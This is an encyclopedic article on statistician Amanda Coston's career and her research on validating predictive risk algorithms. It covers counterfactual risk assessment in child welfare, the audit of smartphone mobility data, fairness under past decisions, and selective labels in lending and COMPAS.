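# Amanda Coston: career and research on when predictive algorithms can be trusted to inform decisions

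## Education, fellowships and appointments

Amanda Coston is an assistant professor of statistics at the University of California, Berkeley. She studies when to trust the predictive algorithms that agencies, hospitals and lenders use to help make decisions about people. Her work combines machine learning with causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with what would have happened if someone had acted differently.

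When a neighbor calls a child-welfare hotline to say that a child is going hungry, a county worker must decide whether to send an investigator. To help with this decision, some counties also show the worker a risk assessment, an algorithm that scores how likely a case is to end badly. The county builds it from old calls and what happened to those children afterwards.

Suppose that county workers used to investigate nearly every call about an infant whose parent used opioids, that the visits brought help, and that most of those infants came to no further harm. An algorithm fitted to those records would give the next such call a low score, and a worker who relies on the score may skip the kind of visit that protected the earlier children. This problem is called decision dependency, because past decisions changed the outcomes that the county recorded. Imai (2026), in *Triage Score*, a talk at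 Berkeley's Simons Institute, addresses it by defining a risk assessment as a prediction of the undesired outcome "if no intervention is made". He cites Coston's 2020 study of child-welfare screening among the literature on the subject.

The parent's drug use in this example is a confounder, a factor that influenced both the past decision and the outcome. It prompted the visit and also endangered the child. A statistician can compare investigated and uninvestigated families who share this factor only if the county recorded it. If a worker inferred it from the caller's voice and didn't write it down, the effect of the visit can't be separated from the reasons for it.

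Another problem would remain even with better records of past decisions, because the county rarely observes neglect itself. Instead, it records a proxy outcome that stands in for neglect, such as whether the agency later placed the child in foster care. That outcome may partly reflect how closely the agency was watching the family. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, raises the concern that child welfare screening tools may simply pick out the families who have the most contact with social services.

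### Princeton, industry and Carnegie Mellon

Coston graduated from Princeton in 2013 with a degree in computer science and a certificate in public and international affairs. She wrote her thesis on machine learning techniques for diagnosing tuberculosis in children. Her thesis adviser was Robert Schapire, a computer scientist known for boosting, a way of combining many weak prediction rules into a strong one.

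Coston then worked outside academia for four years. According to the CV she posted in 2024, she was a program manager on Microsoft's search engine Bing until 2015 and a data scientist at the advisory firm Teneo until 2017. In 2017 she also built the analytics for HiviSasa, a citizen-journalism website in Kenya. She served as a court-appointed special advocate for part of her time at Microsoft, representing children's interests in family-law cases. She began to study child-welfare screening some years later.

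From 2017 to 2023 she did a joint PhD in machine learning and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) in Pittsburgh, earning a master's in machine learning in 2019. The degree combines technical training in machine learning with policy questions about what an agency is trying to achieve, what it can measure, and whom its decisions affect.

One of her two advisers, Alexandra Chouldechova, studies the fairness of risk assessments. She and colleagues examined the tool that Allegheny County, which surrounds Pittsburgh, uses to screen calls about child maltreatment. The Centre for Social Data Analytics reported in *Analysis of screening tool wins best paper award at international fairness conference* that the organizers of the 2018 prize praised the study as careful and focused on fairness. The other adviser, Edward Kennedy, works on causal inference, especially how to estimate the effect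 of an intervention with flexible machine learning methods. Alan Mishler, a co-author of Coston's, combines the two subjects in work listed in his CV. One of his 2021 papers, with Kennedy, deals with the obstacles to valid causal estimates from machine learning. In another, he, Kennedy and Chouldechova adjust a finished risk assessment to equalize a causal version of its error rates across groups.

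Coston defended her thesis, *Principled Machine Learning for Societally Consequential Decision Making*, in April 2023. Hoda Heidari and Sendhil Mullainathan joined the two advisers on the committee. Heidari, a computer scientist at CMU, works on the social and ethical side of machine learning. Mullainathan, an economist, co-wrote the best-known study of a misleading proxy outcome, which found that a healthcare algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients because it predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for their needs. The thesis won CMU's William W. Cooper Doctoral Dissertation Award, for work in management or management science, and received an honorable mention in the School of Computer Science's dissertation competition.

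In the abstract of a 2022 talk, which UT Austin published, Coston argued that debate about responsible AI concentrates on fairness and ethics and often overlooks "first-order questions of validity". Her evidence came from child welfare and consumer lending. She wrote that failing to correct for confounding, missing data or a skewed sample also invalidated fairness assessments based on the data.

### Research stays at IBM, Facebook and Stanford

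Coston held three shorter posts during her doctorate. In 2018 she was a Science for Social Good fellow at IBM Research, where she worked on a problem insurers and lenders face when they enter a new market: they have outcomes only for their old customers, who differ from the new ones, and the law or a lack of data may keep them from knowing customers' race or other protected attributes. In *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes*, Coston, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2019) proposed two ways of weighting the available records so that a model would carry over to the new market and still treat groups comparably. One method can be used when protected attributes are missing for the new customers, and the other when they are missing for the old ones. The motivating cases were health insurance in the United States and mobile-money loans in East Africa. Coston and six co-inventors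 hold a US patent on the approach, granted in 2022.

Coston was a research fellow at Stanford Law School's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) in 2020, where she carried out an audit that *The Wall Street Journal* and *VentureBeat* later covered. In 2021, she worked at Facebook, assessing the fairness of Instagram Reels, the short-video service, to the people who make the videos.

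### The audit of smartphone mobility data

When COVID-19 spread in 2020, health agencies wanted to know where people were going. SafeGraph, a company that collects location data from phone apps, released much of its data for free. The data covered roughly 47 million devices in the United States and gave hourly visit counts for more than six million places, including shops, schools, parks and churches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used it to study social distancing, and the California governor's office and several cities used it to inform policy.

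SafeGraph did not disclose which apps supplied the data, so outsiders could not work out whom the data missed. The company ran its own check and judged the sample well balanced, but it compared only national totals, one attribute at a time, and inferred phone owners' race from the makeup of the neighborhood where each phone spent its nights.

An outside audit needed an independent count of who had visited a place, and such counts are rare. In *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, Coston, Lu and colleagues (2020) used North Carolina's voter records, which show who voted in person on election day and include age and race. They matched 539,607 voters in the November 2018 general election to 558 polling places that SafeGraph also tracked. They excluded doubtful address matches, as well as schools, where daily traffic varies too much. That left about a fifth of the state's polling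 places, but the voters there closely resembled the state's voters as a whole in age and race.

For each polling place they computed what they called coverage:

coverage = (phones on election day − normal phones) ÷ voters

"Normal" here means the average of the day before and the day after, which removes people who were in the building for some other reason. The data did passably on a basic check. Traffic jumped on election day, and places with more voters tended to show more extra phones (rank correlation 0.38). But the data were very noisy. Where SafeGraph registered 20 extra phones, anywhere from about 300 to 2,300 people had voted.

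Coverage fell as the share of voters over 65 rose (a rank correlation of −0.14) and as the share of non-white voters rose (−0.11). These correlations are weak, and differences between the buildings alone might have produced them, for example if younger people vote in busy community centers and older people in quiet fire stations. Such differences should also appear on ordinary days, so Coston and colleagues reran the calculation with phone counts from 40 ordinary weekdays, keeping the election-day voters fixed. For both age and race, the correlation was more negative on election day than on any of the 40 weekdays, which gives the reported p-value of about 0.024, or one day in 41. With age and race in the same regression, the result for age was just as strong and the result for race was a little weaker (p = 0.049).

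The effect on health policy looks larger than the correlations suggest. The team considered an agency that hands out masks in proportion to foot traffic. They split the polling places at the median for age and for race, then compared the share of masks each group would get based on SafeGraph's counts with the share it would get based on actual turnout.

| Voters at the polling place | Share by SafeGraph | Share by turnout | Difference |
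|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, more white | 33% | 25% | +33% |
| Younger, more non-white | 33% | 35% | −5% |
| Older, more white | 19% | 18% | +9% |
| Older, more non-white | 13% | 21% | −37% |

Older places with more non-white voters would receive over a third less than their due, and younger, whiter places would receive a third more. Both gaps are statistically significant. Older places with mostly white voters would receive about what they are due, so the shortfall depends on age and race together. Because younger voters in North Carolina are also more often non-white, checking either attribute alone tends to understate the gap.

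The team also tried a rule that places testing sites at the busiest locations. Among locations with the same SafeGraph rank, each additional percentage point of voters over 65 was associated with a loss of about five places relative to the ranking by true turnout, and each additional percentage point of non-white voters with a loss of slightly less than one place.

The audit is about places, so it cannot establish that any given older person's phone is missing from the data. That matters little to an agency that sends masks and testing sites to places. Other assumptions matter more. The result would not apply to ordinary days if, for example, older voters left their phones at home only when they went to vote. It also comes from one election in one state. The method is unsuitable for routine monitoring because polling places change and someone has to match them by hand each time. Given these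 limits, the authors advised that agencies could use the data but should combine it with other information before allocating anything.

### Microsoft Research, Berkeley and the AI2050 fellowship

In July 2023 Coston joined Microsoft Research New England as a postdoctoral researcher in its machine learning and statistics team. Microsoft described her focus as the validity, equity and governance of algorithms in settings with serious social consequences. She became an assistant professor in Berkeley's statistics department in 2024, and her website lists her as instructor of its causal inference course, STAT 156/256.

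Her main research award is an AI2050 early career fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, which named her one of nineteen fellows in March 2024 (Schmidt Sciences, 2024). AI2050 supports work on what would have to go right for AI to benefit society by 2050. Each fellow could receive up to $300,000 over two years. Coston's project falls under the second of the program's "hard problems", assurance, which means establishing that an AI system does what people intend it to do.

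The project is about AI that predicts outcomes, often for decisions in healthcare or criminal justice. According to Schmidt Sciences, Coston is to develop tools for assessing "whether AI predicts the intended quantity" and whether it will behave as intended once in use. Her methods are to come from nonparametric statistics (which makes few assumptions about the shape of the data), human-computer interaction and the social sciences. Her 2026 paper, which she wrote alone and with AI2050 support, addresses the first aim with a statistical test of whether an algorithm predicts its intended outcome better than an outcome it should not predict.

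As a doctoral student, Coston held fellowships from the National Science Foundation, Tata Consultancy Services (2019), the law firm K&L Gates (2020) and Meta (2022). The K&L Gates award at CMU is for ethics and computational technologies. In 2022, shortly before she finished her doctorate, three universities chose her for programs that showcase promising young researchers: UT Austin in electrical engineering and computer science, Maryland in machine learning, and Chicago in data science.

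CMU's Heinz College gave Coston its Suresh Konda award, for a student's first research paper, for the child-welfare study. Chouldechova, her adviser, said in remarks published by the university that Coston's research "should become the new standard practice" for deciding which calls to investigate first. This was a hope for the work, not evidence that any county had adopted it. In 2023 Coston shared two best-paper awards. One was at a conference on trustworthy machine learning, for a paper on when the use of a predictive algorithm is justified. The other was at the main conference on algorithmic fairness, for a paper on correcting for proxy outcomes and the effects of past decisions together.

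### Collaborators

Coston tends to work with different co-authors on different topics. She works with Kennedy and Chouldechova on evaluating and building risk assessments by causal methods, and Mishler joined them for the child-welfare study. She and Kennedy have also looked for racial bias in police traffic stops. She works with the economist Ashesh Rambachan on gaps in data, especially in lending, where a bank never learns whether applicants it rejected would have repaid.

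Coston shares an interest in proxy outcomes with Luke Guerdan, Kenneth Holstein and Zhiwei Steven Wu, her co-authors on the prize-winning fairness paper. Holstein also belongs to a group with Anna Kawakami, Haiyi Zhu and Heidari that studies whether an agency should build a given tool in the first place. In 2024 that group produced the *Situate AI Guidebook*, a toolkit to help public agencies and the people around them deliberate about AI proposals before development begins. Coston's 2023 study with Anjalie Field and others examines the risk of racial bias when child protective services use software to process written text.

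*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent and much larger collaboration, with 35 authors including Guerdan, Imai and Daniel Ho, who worked with Coston on the mobility audit. The paper is about automated decision systems that designers set up as prediction problems, although the institutions that adopt them mean to intervene in people's lives.

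## Judging a risk score by what would happen without intervention

Because of decision dependency, a model fitted to a county's past calls does not predict what will happen to a child if nobody visits. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2020) shows how to build a score that does, but it is mostly about how to test such a score when the records don't contain the outcome it predicts.

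### The target and the assumptions behind it

For each call, X is the set of features on record, such as the allegations and the family's history with the county. T is the decision, with T = 1 if the county investigated and T = 0 if not. Y is the recorded outcome, with Y = 1 for a bad one. In this study a bad outcome is a re-referral, which is another hotline call about the child within six months.

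Each call also has two potential outcomes. Y⁰ is what would happen without an investigation, and Y¹ is what would happen with one. The county sees only one of the two. The baseline decision is T = 0, so the risk that matters to the worker is the probability that Y⁰ = 1.

An observational model estimates E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome among calls with features X, whereas a counterfactual model estimates E[Y⁰ | X], the average outcome if the county had investigated none of those calls. The two averages would be equal if investigations changed nothing, and they differ most for the families whom investigations help most.

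Suppose a county hotline receives 100 calls that look alike on every recorded feature. The county investigates 60 of them, and 6 of those lead to a re-referral. It doesn't investigate the other 40, and 16 of those lead to one. The recorded risk is 22% across all 100 calls, but 40% among the families who weren't investigated. If the 60 investigated families resemble the other 40, 24 of them would have been re-referred without an investigation, and the right score for the next such call is 40%, whereas an observational model would give it 22%.

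That "if" rests on three assumptions, which are standard in causal inference:

- **Consistency:** Y = T·Y¹ + (1 − T)·Y⁰. The recorded outcome is the potential outcome that belongs to the decision the county actually took. This fails if investigating one family changes what happens to another, and the team therefore gave all children in a family the same value of T. Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2023), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, point out that it also fails when one label in the records covers several different treatments.
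- **Exchangeability:** Y⁰ ⊥ T | X. Among calls with the same recorded features, the decision is unrelated to what would happen without a visit. In other words, the county recorded every confounder.
- **Positivity:** π(X) < 1, where π(X) = P(T = 1 | X) is the propensity score. Every kind of call had some chance of going uninvestigated.

Exchangeability cannot be tested, because a test would need Y⁰ for the families that the county investigated. Coston and colleagues thought the assumption reasonable here because the records hold most of the information that call screeners use. Coston's later work on incomplete data addresses what to do when it fails. Checking consistency mostly requires knowing how the agency works. Positivity is the easiest to check, since an analyst can estimate the propensity scores and drop the calls that were almost certain to get an investigation, for which a worker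 doesn't need a score anyway. In *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (2021), a follow-up with the same county's data, Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova dropped about a fifth of the calls because the estimated propensity was above 0.99.

Under these assumptions, an analyst can build a counterfactual model by fitting an ordinary classifier to only the uninvestigated calls. Exchangeability gives E[Y⁰ | X] = E[Y⁰ | X, T = 0], and by consistency the right-hand side equals E[Y | X, T = 0], which involves only recorded quantities. The team also tried keeping all the calls and adding T to the features of the observational model, but on simulated data that model still underestimated the risk of the treated cases.

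### The doubly robust estimator

Testing is harder, because Y⁰ is missing for every investigated call. One option is to fill in the missing values with predictions from an outcome model, ŝ₀(X). The result then depends on the accuracy of that model, and the test is circular if ŝ₀ is also the model under test. The other option is to weight the uninvestigated calls so that they represent all calls. If 40% of a certain kind of call went uninvestigated, each uninvestigated call of that kind counts 1/0.4 = 2.5 times. This result depends on the accuracy of the estimated propensity scores, π̂(X).

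The doubly robust estimator combines the two:

estimate of E[Y⁰] = (1/n) Σᵢ [ ŝ₀(Xᵢ) + (1 − Tᵢ)/(1 − π̂(Xᵢ)) × (Yᵢ − ŝ₀(Xᵢ)) ]

The estimator starts with the outcome model's prediction for every call. It then measures the prediction error on the uninvestigated calls, where Y⁰ is known, and scales that error up to the whole set of calls. For investigated calls, 1 − T is zero, so the correction is zero.

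Suppose that the outcome model wrongly predicts 30% for each of the 100 calls. Among the 40 uninvestigated ones it predicts 12 re-referrals, and there were 16. The correction is

(1/100) × (1/0.4) × (16 − 12) = 0.10

or 10 points, which brings the estimate back to 40%. Now suppose instead that the outcome model is right and the propensity model is wrong. The predictions for the uninvestigated calls add up to 16, the difference is zero, and the estimate stays at 40% whatever the weights are.

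If both models are wrong, some error remains. With a prediction of 30% and a propensity of 0.5 in place of 0.6, the correction is 8 points and the estimate is 38%. The remaining error of 2 points is the product of the outcome model's 10-point error and the weight's error of one fifth. Flexible machine learning methods approach the truth slowly as data accumulate, but because the two errors multiply, the combined estimate can still converge as fast as a simple average, with valid confidence intervals. The method does not correct for an unrecorded confounder, which would bias both models.

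The bracketed term also stands in for Y⁰ on each call, so analysts can use it to estimate the usual performance measures. Averaging it over the flagged calls estimates precision (the share of flagged cases that would end badly without intervention). Dividing its total over flagged calls by its total over all calls estimates recall (among all cases that would end badly without intervention, the share the model flags).

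Boyer and colleagues extended the approach to other measures of performance. They write that this problem has generally been neglected, and name the 2020 paper as an exception. They also separated the features needed for the evaluation from those the tool uses. For example, a hospital can gather a long list of confounders once, to fit and test a model of patients' heart disease risk if they did not take statins, and then give doctors a tool that needs only a few measurements.

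### Three evaluations of the same models

Coston and colleagues compared this estimator with two common ways of testing a risk assessment. The most common is to compare scores with recorded outcomes. In the 100-call example, only 22 families came back, so this test would make the correct score of 40% look far too high and the observational model's 22% look perfect.

The other is to test only on untreated cases, where the recorded outcome is Y⁰. That works in the example because the 100 calls are alike. It can fail when the agency intervenes more often in some kinds of cases than in others. Call screeners are more likely to investigate when the alleged perpetrator has a history of abuse, and the county has more information about such people. A model could therefore separate high from low risk better or worse among these families than among the rest, and a test on uninvestigated calls would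 not show the difference.

To find out which evaluation comes closest to the truth, the team simulated 100,000 cases in which they knew the outcome both with and without intervention. Intervention cut each case's risk to a tenth of what it would otherwise have been. Past decision-makers intervened more often in risky cases and also favored one of two groups, treating 71% of its members compared with 40% of the other group's. Bad outcomes would have occurred in 40% of cases without intervention, but the recorded rate was 17%.

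The counterfactual model was better, but the test on recorded outcomes ranked the observational model higher. The test on untreated cases gave inaccurate curves, and the doubly robust evaluation came closest to the true performance. However, the identifying assumptions held by design, and the outcome and propensity models both had the correct form, so the simulation did not test what happens when one of them is wrong. The counterfactual model's advantage also depends on how well the intervention works. In a version where intervention only halved the risk, the two models ranked cases about equally well, although the counterfactual model's probabilities were still more accurate.

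In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, Neher and Wolfson (2026) use both the estimator and the simulation design in a method that searches for groups of patients for whom a clinical risk model works badly. The groups do not have to be specified beforehand.

### The Allegheny County study

The team then turned to over 30,000 calls to the hotline in Allegheny County, each with more than 1,000 features. They chose re-referral as the outcome partly out of necessity. Earlier work had predicted whether the agency would remove the child from home, but the county can observe that only for families it investigates, so it cannot reveal the risk without an investigation. (Whether a second call is a good measure of harm is another matter.)

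The three evaluations gave different results. The observational model looked better on recorded outcomes, and the two models looked about equal on uninvestigated calls. In the doubly robust evaluation, the counterfactual model was better both at ranking calls and at giving accurate probabilities, and the observational model underestimated risk for both Black and white families. The counterfactual model looked badly calibrated by race on recorded outcomes but was well calibrated for both groups in the doubly robust evaluation. Coston and her coauthors attribute the apparent miscalibration to more frequent investigation of Black families, which lowered their recorded risk.

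Nobody knows the true Y⁰ for the investigated families, so the team compared the models' scores with social workers' later decisions. After an investigation, workers may offer the family services, and in the most serious cases they place the child outside the home. If workers judge risk competently, scores should be lowest for calls the county screened out, higher for investigated families, higher still for those offered services, and highest for placed children. The counterfactual model's scores followed this order. The observational model gave high scores to a larger share of the screened-out calls than of any other group.

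The next table shows how well each model predicted the later decisions, although the team trained both only to predict re-referral. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a case with the outcome scores higher than a case without it, so 0.50 is no better than guessing.

| Later decision | Observational model | Counterfactual model |
|---|---|---|
| Child placed outside the home | 0.48 | 0.62 |
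| Family accepted for services | 0.40 | 0.63 |

The county was investigating about half of all calls. If it had used the observational model's scores to choose the same share, it would have screened out nearly 50% of the cases that ended in placement. With the counterfactual model's scores, it would have screened out 27% of them.

This is good evidence against the observational model, which had the same features as the counterfactual model but ranked families almost backwards by the workers' standard. It is weaker evidence that the counterfactual model's scores are right. Placement happens after an investigation, so it reflects risk under T = 1, and the comparison helps only to the extent that the same factors drive risk with and without a visit. Some agreement with later workers is also unsurprising, because the features included the call workers' own ratings of risk and danger. If workers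 systematically overrate the danger in certain families, a model that shares their error would also do well in this comparison. And a correct ordering cannot show that a score of 40% means a 40% risk. Even without these problems, 0.62 would be a modest result.

The study was also retrospective, so it could not show whether workers would decide better with the new score. Its measures suit agencies that have to act on the riskiest cases, as child-welfare agencies do. An agency that wants to help the people who would gain most needs to know the difference between Y⁰ and Y¹, and Coston and colleagues say their method can be adapted to estimate this. Such a tool can help only if staff use it. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot in which randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool that recommended job programs by their estimated effect on each client, but the caseworkers largely ignored it.

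### Fairness measured against the baseline outcome

Many definitions of fairness compare error rates across groups, and past decisions distort the recorded rates too. Coston and colleagues give the example of a school that wants to predict who will fail an exam without a tutor. Everyone who gets a tutor passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend.

Suppose there are 100 boys and 100 girls, 30 of each would fail without a tutor, and 15 of those 30 boys get a tutor and pass. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor flags 30 boys and 30 girls. It flagged none of the 70 girls who pass but 15 of the 85 boys who pass, a false positive rate of 18% for boys. The model looks biased against boys, but it was right that those 15 would have failed without a tutor. The same illusion arises if boys and girls attend tutoring equally but it helps only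 the boys.

Coston and her coauthors therefore define fairness by the baseline outcome Y⁰, the outcome that would occur without intervention. The usual criterion, equalized odds, requires the prediction Ŷ to be independent of group A given the observed outcome Y (Ŷ ⊥ A | Y), so that false positive and false negative rates are the same in both groups. The counterfactual version replaces Y with Y⁰.

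They proved that a model satisfying the usual version also satisfies the counterfactual one only if a particular balance condition holds. This is because recorded bad outcomes include both people who did badly without help and people who did badly despite it, in proportions that depend on who got help and how well it worked. The condition holds reliably only if past decisions favored neither group among people with the same prediction and baseline risk, and the groups have the same rate of bad outcomes as each other both with and without intervention. Otherwise, it holds only if the terms happen to cancel. Similar theorems cover equal precision and equal rates of bad outcomes. The proofs don't assume exchangeability, so they hold even where the agency failed to record a confounder.

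Equalizing recorded error rates can therefore do harm. The team took the simulation's counterfactual model, which had equal true error rates across the two groups, and applied a standard method for equalizing its recorded error rates. In the results below, the miss rate is the average of one minus the score among cases that end badly, and the false alarm rate is the average score among cases that end well.

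| Measure | Often-treated group: before → after | Less-treated group: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded miss rate | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.56 → 0.63 |
| Recorded false alarm rate | 0.39 → 0.35 | 0.39 → 0.35 |
| Counterfactual miss rate | 0.50 → 0.58 | 0.50 → 0.64 |
| Counterfactual false alarm rate | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.33 → 0.34 |

The method closed a recorded gap of two points but opened a counterfactual gap of six, to the disadvantage of the group that past decision-makers had treated less often. The size of the harm depends on the setting, and the corrected model's gaps were only about one point when intervention cut risk to 30% of its baseline level instead of 10%. The team did not run the experiment on the Allegheny data, where the relevant rates were already similar by race.

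### A different "counterfactual fairness"

The phrase "counterfactual fairness" usually refers to a different idea. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) calls a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group, such as another race or sex. Coston and colleagues instead imagine the agency making a different decision about the same person.

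Coston and colleagues argue that assessing a person's risk by imagining them with a different race or sex can be counterproductive. For example, a girl might be likely to fail because her teachers gave her less support than they gave boys. Had she been a boy all along, she might not need a tutor, so a school that used this approach would deny her one. The approach is also technically difficult, because estimating what would have happened if someone had been of another race or sex requires either a full causal model of their life or leaving out useful features such as prior history.

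The 2020 paper defined counterfactual equalized odds but gave no way to achieve it. In 2021, Mishler and colleagues published a method that takes an existing tool that labels people high or low risk and flips some of the labels at random, with probabilities that depend only on the person's group and original label. The method chooses the probabilities that minimize errors while keeping the gaps between groups' counterfactual error rates under a limit the user sets, and it uses doubly robust estimates throughout. Because it needs no access to the tool's inner workings, it could work with commercial products.

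They also simulated what can happen without it in a school district where 40% of minority students and 20% of majority students would fail without a tutor. Before the district adopts the tool, 60% of the minority students who need a tutor get one. The tool has equal error rates for the two groups on recorded outcomes. If tutoring always works, their settings imply that the tool would identify 38% of the minority students who need help and 52% of the majority students who do. If the district tutored only the students the tool flagged, and all of them, minority students would be worse off than before.

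The team also tried the method on COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, using data on 5,278 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They estimated that COMPAS wrongly labeled as high risk 43% of the Black defendants and 24% of the white defendants who would not have reoffended if released. Flipping 9% of the labels changed these rates to 39% and 42%, narrowing the gap partly by wrongly labeling more white defendants as high risk. The overall error rate rose from 36% to 39%. The team treats the exercise as an illustration because the data included only a few possible confounders.

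In Allegheny County, the method had little to correct, and it failed when the two kinds of error were weighted unequally. Once a missed case counted more than twice as much as a false alarm, it labeled every family high risk. *FADE* (Mishler and Kennedy, 2021) later presented a more flexible approach that can combine existing models with newly trained ones.

A more basic objection is to using such criteria as rules for decisions. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under mild conditions, if a decision policy must satisfy counterfactual equalized odds, there is almost always another available policy that everyone with a stake in it would prefer, provided that they differ only in how much they value diversity. In the paper's simulated college, dropping the constraint made it possible to admit a more diverse class and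 also produce more graduates. The result also holds for ordinary equalized odds, so it is not a reason to go back to recorded outcomes. Because it applies only to decisions, an agency can still use counterfactual error rates to find out whom its risk assessment misses, without forcing those rates to be equal.

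## Evaluating algorithms when the data are incomplete

The counterfactual model in the Allegheny County study depended on the county having recorded every confounder and being allowed to include all of them in the score. Either condition can fail. Lenders and hospitals have a further problem because they never see some outcomes.

### Features that a score may not use

Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2020), in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, study cases where the training data contain all the confounders but the finished score must be calculated without some of them. One example is the allegation as the call screener hears it from the caller. The county records the call, but when Coston worked with its data, its software could not process speech quickly enough to use it in a score. Another example is race, which may have influenced past screeners but which the county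 does not want the score to use.

Developers commonly drop such features before training, which can bias the score badly. Suppose 100 calls look alike on the permitted features, but half involve a severe allegation. Without an investigation, 60% of the severe calls and 20% of the milder ones would lead to a re-referral, so the correct score based on the permitted features alone is 40%. The county investigated 40 of the severe calls and 10 of the milder ones. That leaves 50 uninvestigated calls, of which 10 are severe (6 re-referrals) and 40 are milder (8 re-referrals). A model trained on those 50 without the allegation gives a score of 14/50, or 28%.

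The remedy has two stages. In the first, the analyst uses both the permitted features, V, and the restricted ones, Z, to fit an outcome model, ŝ₀(V, Z), and a propensity model, π̂(V, Z). In the example, the outcome model gives the rates of 60% and 20%. The analyst then computes a corrected prediction for every call, investigated or not, using the bracketed term of the doubly robust estimator with V and Z in place of X. In the second stage, the analyst fits a final model that predicts the corrected values from V alone, which gives 40% in the example. The final model can be a short linear formula even if the first-stage models are complicated, which helps an agency that wants a score its staff can understand.

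The method still requires positivity, and V and Z together must include every confounder. In a simulation with 500 features, the final score could not use 100 of them, 20 of which were confounders. The common practice had a mean squared error of 16.6, compared with 12.3 for the two stages without the correction and 11.1 with it. But the common practice did best at low levels of confounding when the team used random forests, a method that is flexible but was noisy in this case.

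The team also tried the method on the Allegheny County calls, this time predicting whether a family would be offered services if the county investigated. Race and the allegations were the restricted features. The estimated error fell from 0.290 to 0.249 with two stages and to 0.248 with the doubly robust correction, so nearly all of the gain came from using the restricted features in training. *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) extends the approach from single scores to prediction intervals, under assumptions that also cannot be tested.

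### A fairer model among equally accurate ones

A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which cases have recorded outcomes. If a bank tests a credit score on its existing loans, the test covers only approved applicants, although the bank will use the score to assess everyone who applies.

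*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) addresses this problem when many models are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individual people. A bank may then be able to swap its model for one with a smaller gap between groups and lose little accuracy. The method looks for the smallest gap among models whose loss of accuracy the bank will tolerate, whereas most methods for fair prediction look for the most accurate model within an allowed gap. Coston and her colleagues take this approach because a bank can say what default rate it will accept but has no obvious way to choose an acceptable gap in credit scores. The search can also help an auditor when a company defends a model that disadvantages a protected group as a business necessity, since that defense is hard to sustain if an equally accurate model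 has a smaller gap.

The search trains a model to minimize the gap plus a penalty for falling short of the required accuracy. It raises the penalty if the model is too inaccurate, lowers it if the model is more accurate than required, and repeats. The result is a random mixture of models, which the team reduces to at most two. To handle missing outcomes, the team fits a model that predicts default to the funded loans and uses its predictions as labels, either for the unfunded applicants only or for everyone. This assumes exchangeability and positivity, now for the funding decision.

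They tested it on 7,414 personal loan applications from people new to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. The bank funded 44.9% of them, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. Applicants from disadvantaged regions submitted 21.7% of all applications but received 19.7% of the funded loans. Because nobody knows whether the unfunded applicants would have defaulted, the team simulated funding decisions and defaults from models of the real data. The search narrowed the gap in average predicted risk between disadvantaged and other regions, and the new models ranked applicants about as well as the old ones. A test on funded applicants alone understated the gap for every method. But the simulated defaults depended only on recorded features, so the exchangeability assumption held by design.

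The second test was an audit of COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. The team searched among simple models that use only a defendant's age and number of prior offenses, and kept those whose training loss was within about 1% of COMPAS's. The table gives the average predicted risk for Black defendants minus the average for white defendants.

| Defendants compared | Smallest gap in the set | Largest gap in the set | COMPAS |
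|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

COMPAS has a larger gap than any of these models on all three measures, so accuracy does not justify the full gap. It may justify part of it, since no model in the set closed the gap among defendants who did not reoffend. The team could not correct for the selective labels problem because the data included neither features nor outcomes for defendants who stayed in jail.

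### Bounds when a confounder is missing

A loan goes ahead only if the bank approves it and the applicant accepts the terms. Some applicants decline because a competitor offered them a better deal, and the bank may never learn why. Exchangeability then fails, and more data of the same kind will not restore it. In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) replace the single estimate with a range.

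Among applicants with the same features x, let μ₁(x) be the default rate of those the bank funded and π₀(x) the share it did not fund. Let δ(x) be the difference between the default rate that the unfunded applicants would have had and the rate of the funded ones. Then

true risk = μ₁(x) + π₀(x) × δ(x)

The records supply everything except δ(x), so the user has to set bounds on it, for instance by assuming that the unfunded applicants' default rate is between Γ_low μ₁(x) and Γ_high μ₁(x). Setting both Γ_low and Γ_high to 1 brings back the assumption that the bank recorded every confounder.

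Suppose 300 applicants look alike, the bank funded 100 of them, and 3 of those defaulted. If the other 200 are at least as risky as the funded applicants and at most twice as risky, between 3% and 6% of them would have defaulted if funded. The risk for the whole group is then between 3% and 5%. Without that assumption, anywhere from none to all of the 200 might have defaulted, so the risk for the whole group could be anywhere from 1% to 68%.

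Other information can sometimes set the limits. For example, the bank may know whether unfunded applicants defaulted on a credit card. Random assignment also helps. If a court assigns defendants to judges at random and one judge releases 90% of a certain kind of defendant, only 10% of those defendants' outcomes are missing from that judge's caseload, so the risk for all such defendants is known to within 10 percentage points. Other methods use a limit on how strongly an unrecorded factor could have influenced the past decision. Rambachan and colleagues consider that influence harder to judge when people made the decision, but they show how to convert such limits into the kind their own method uses.

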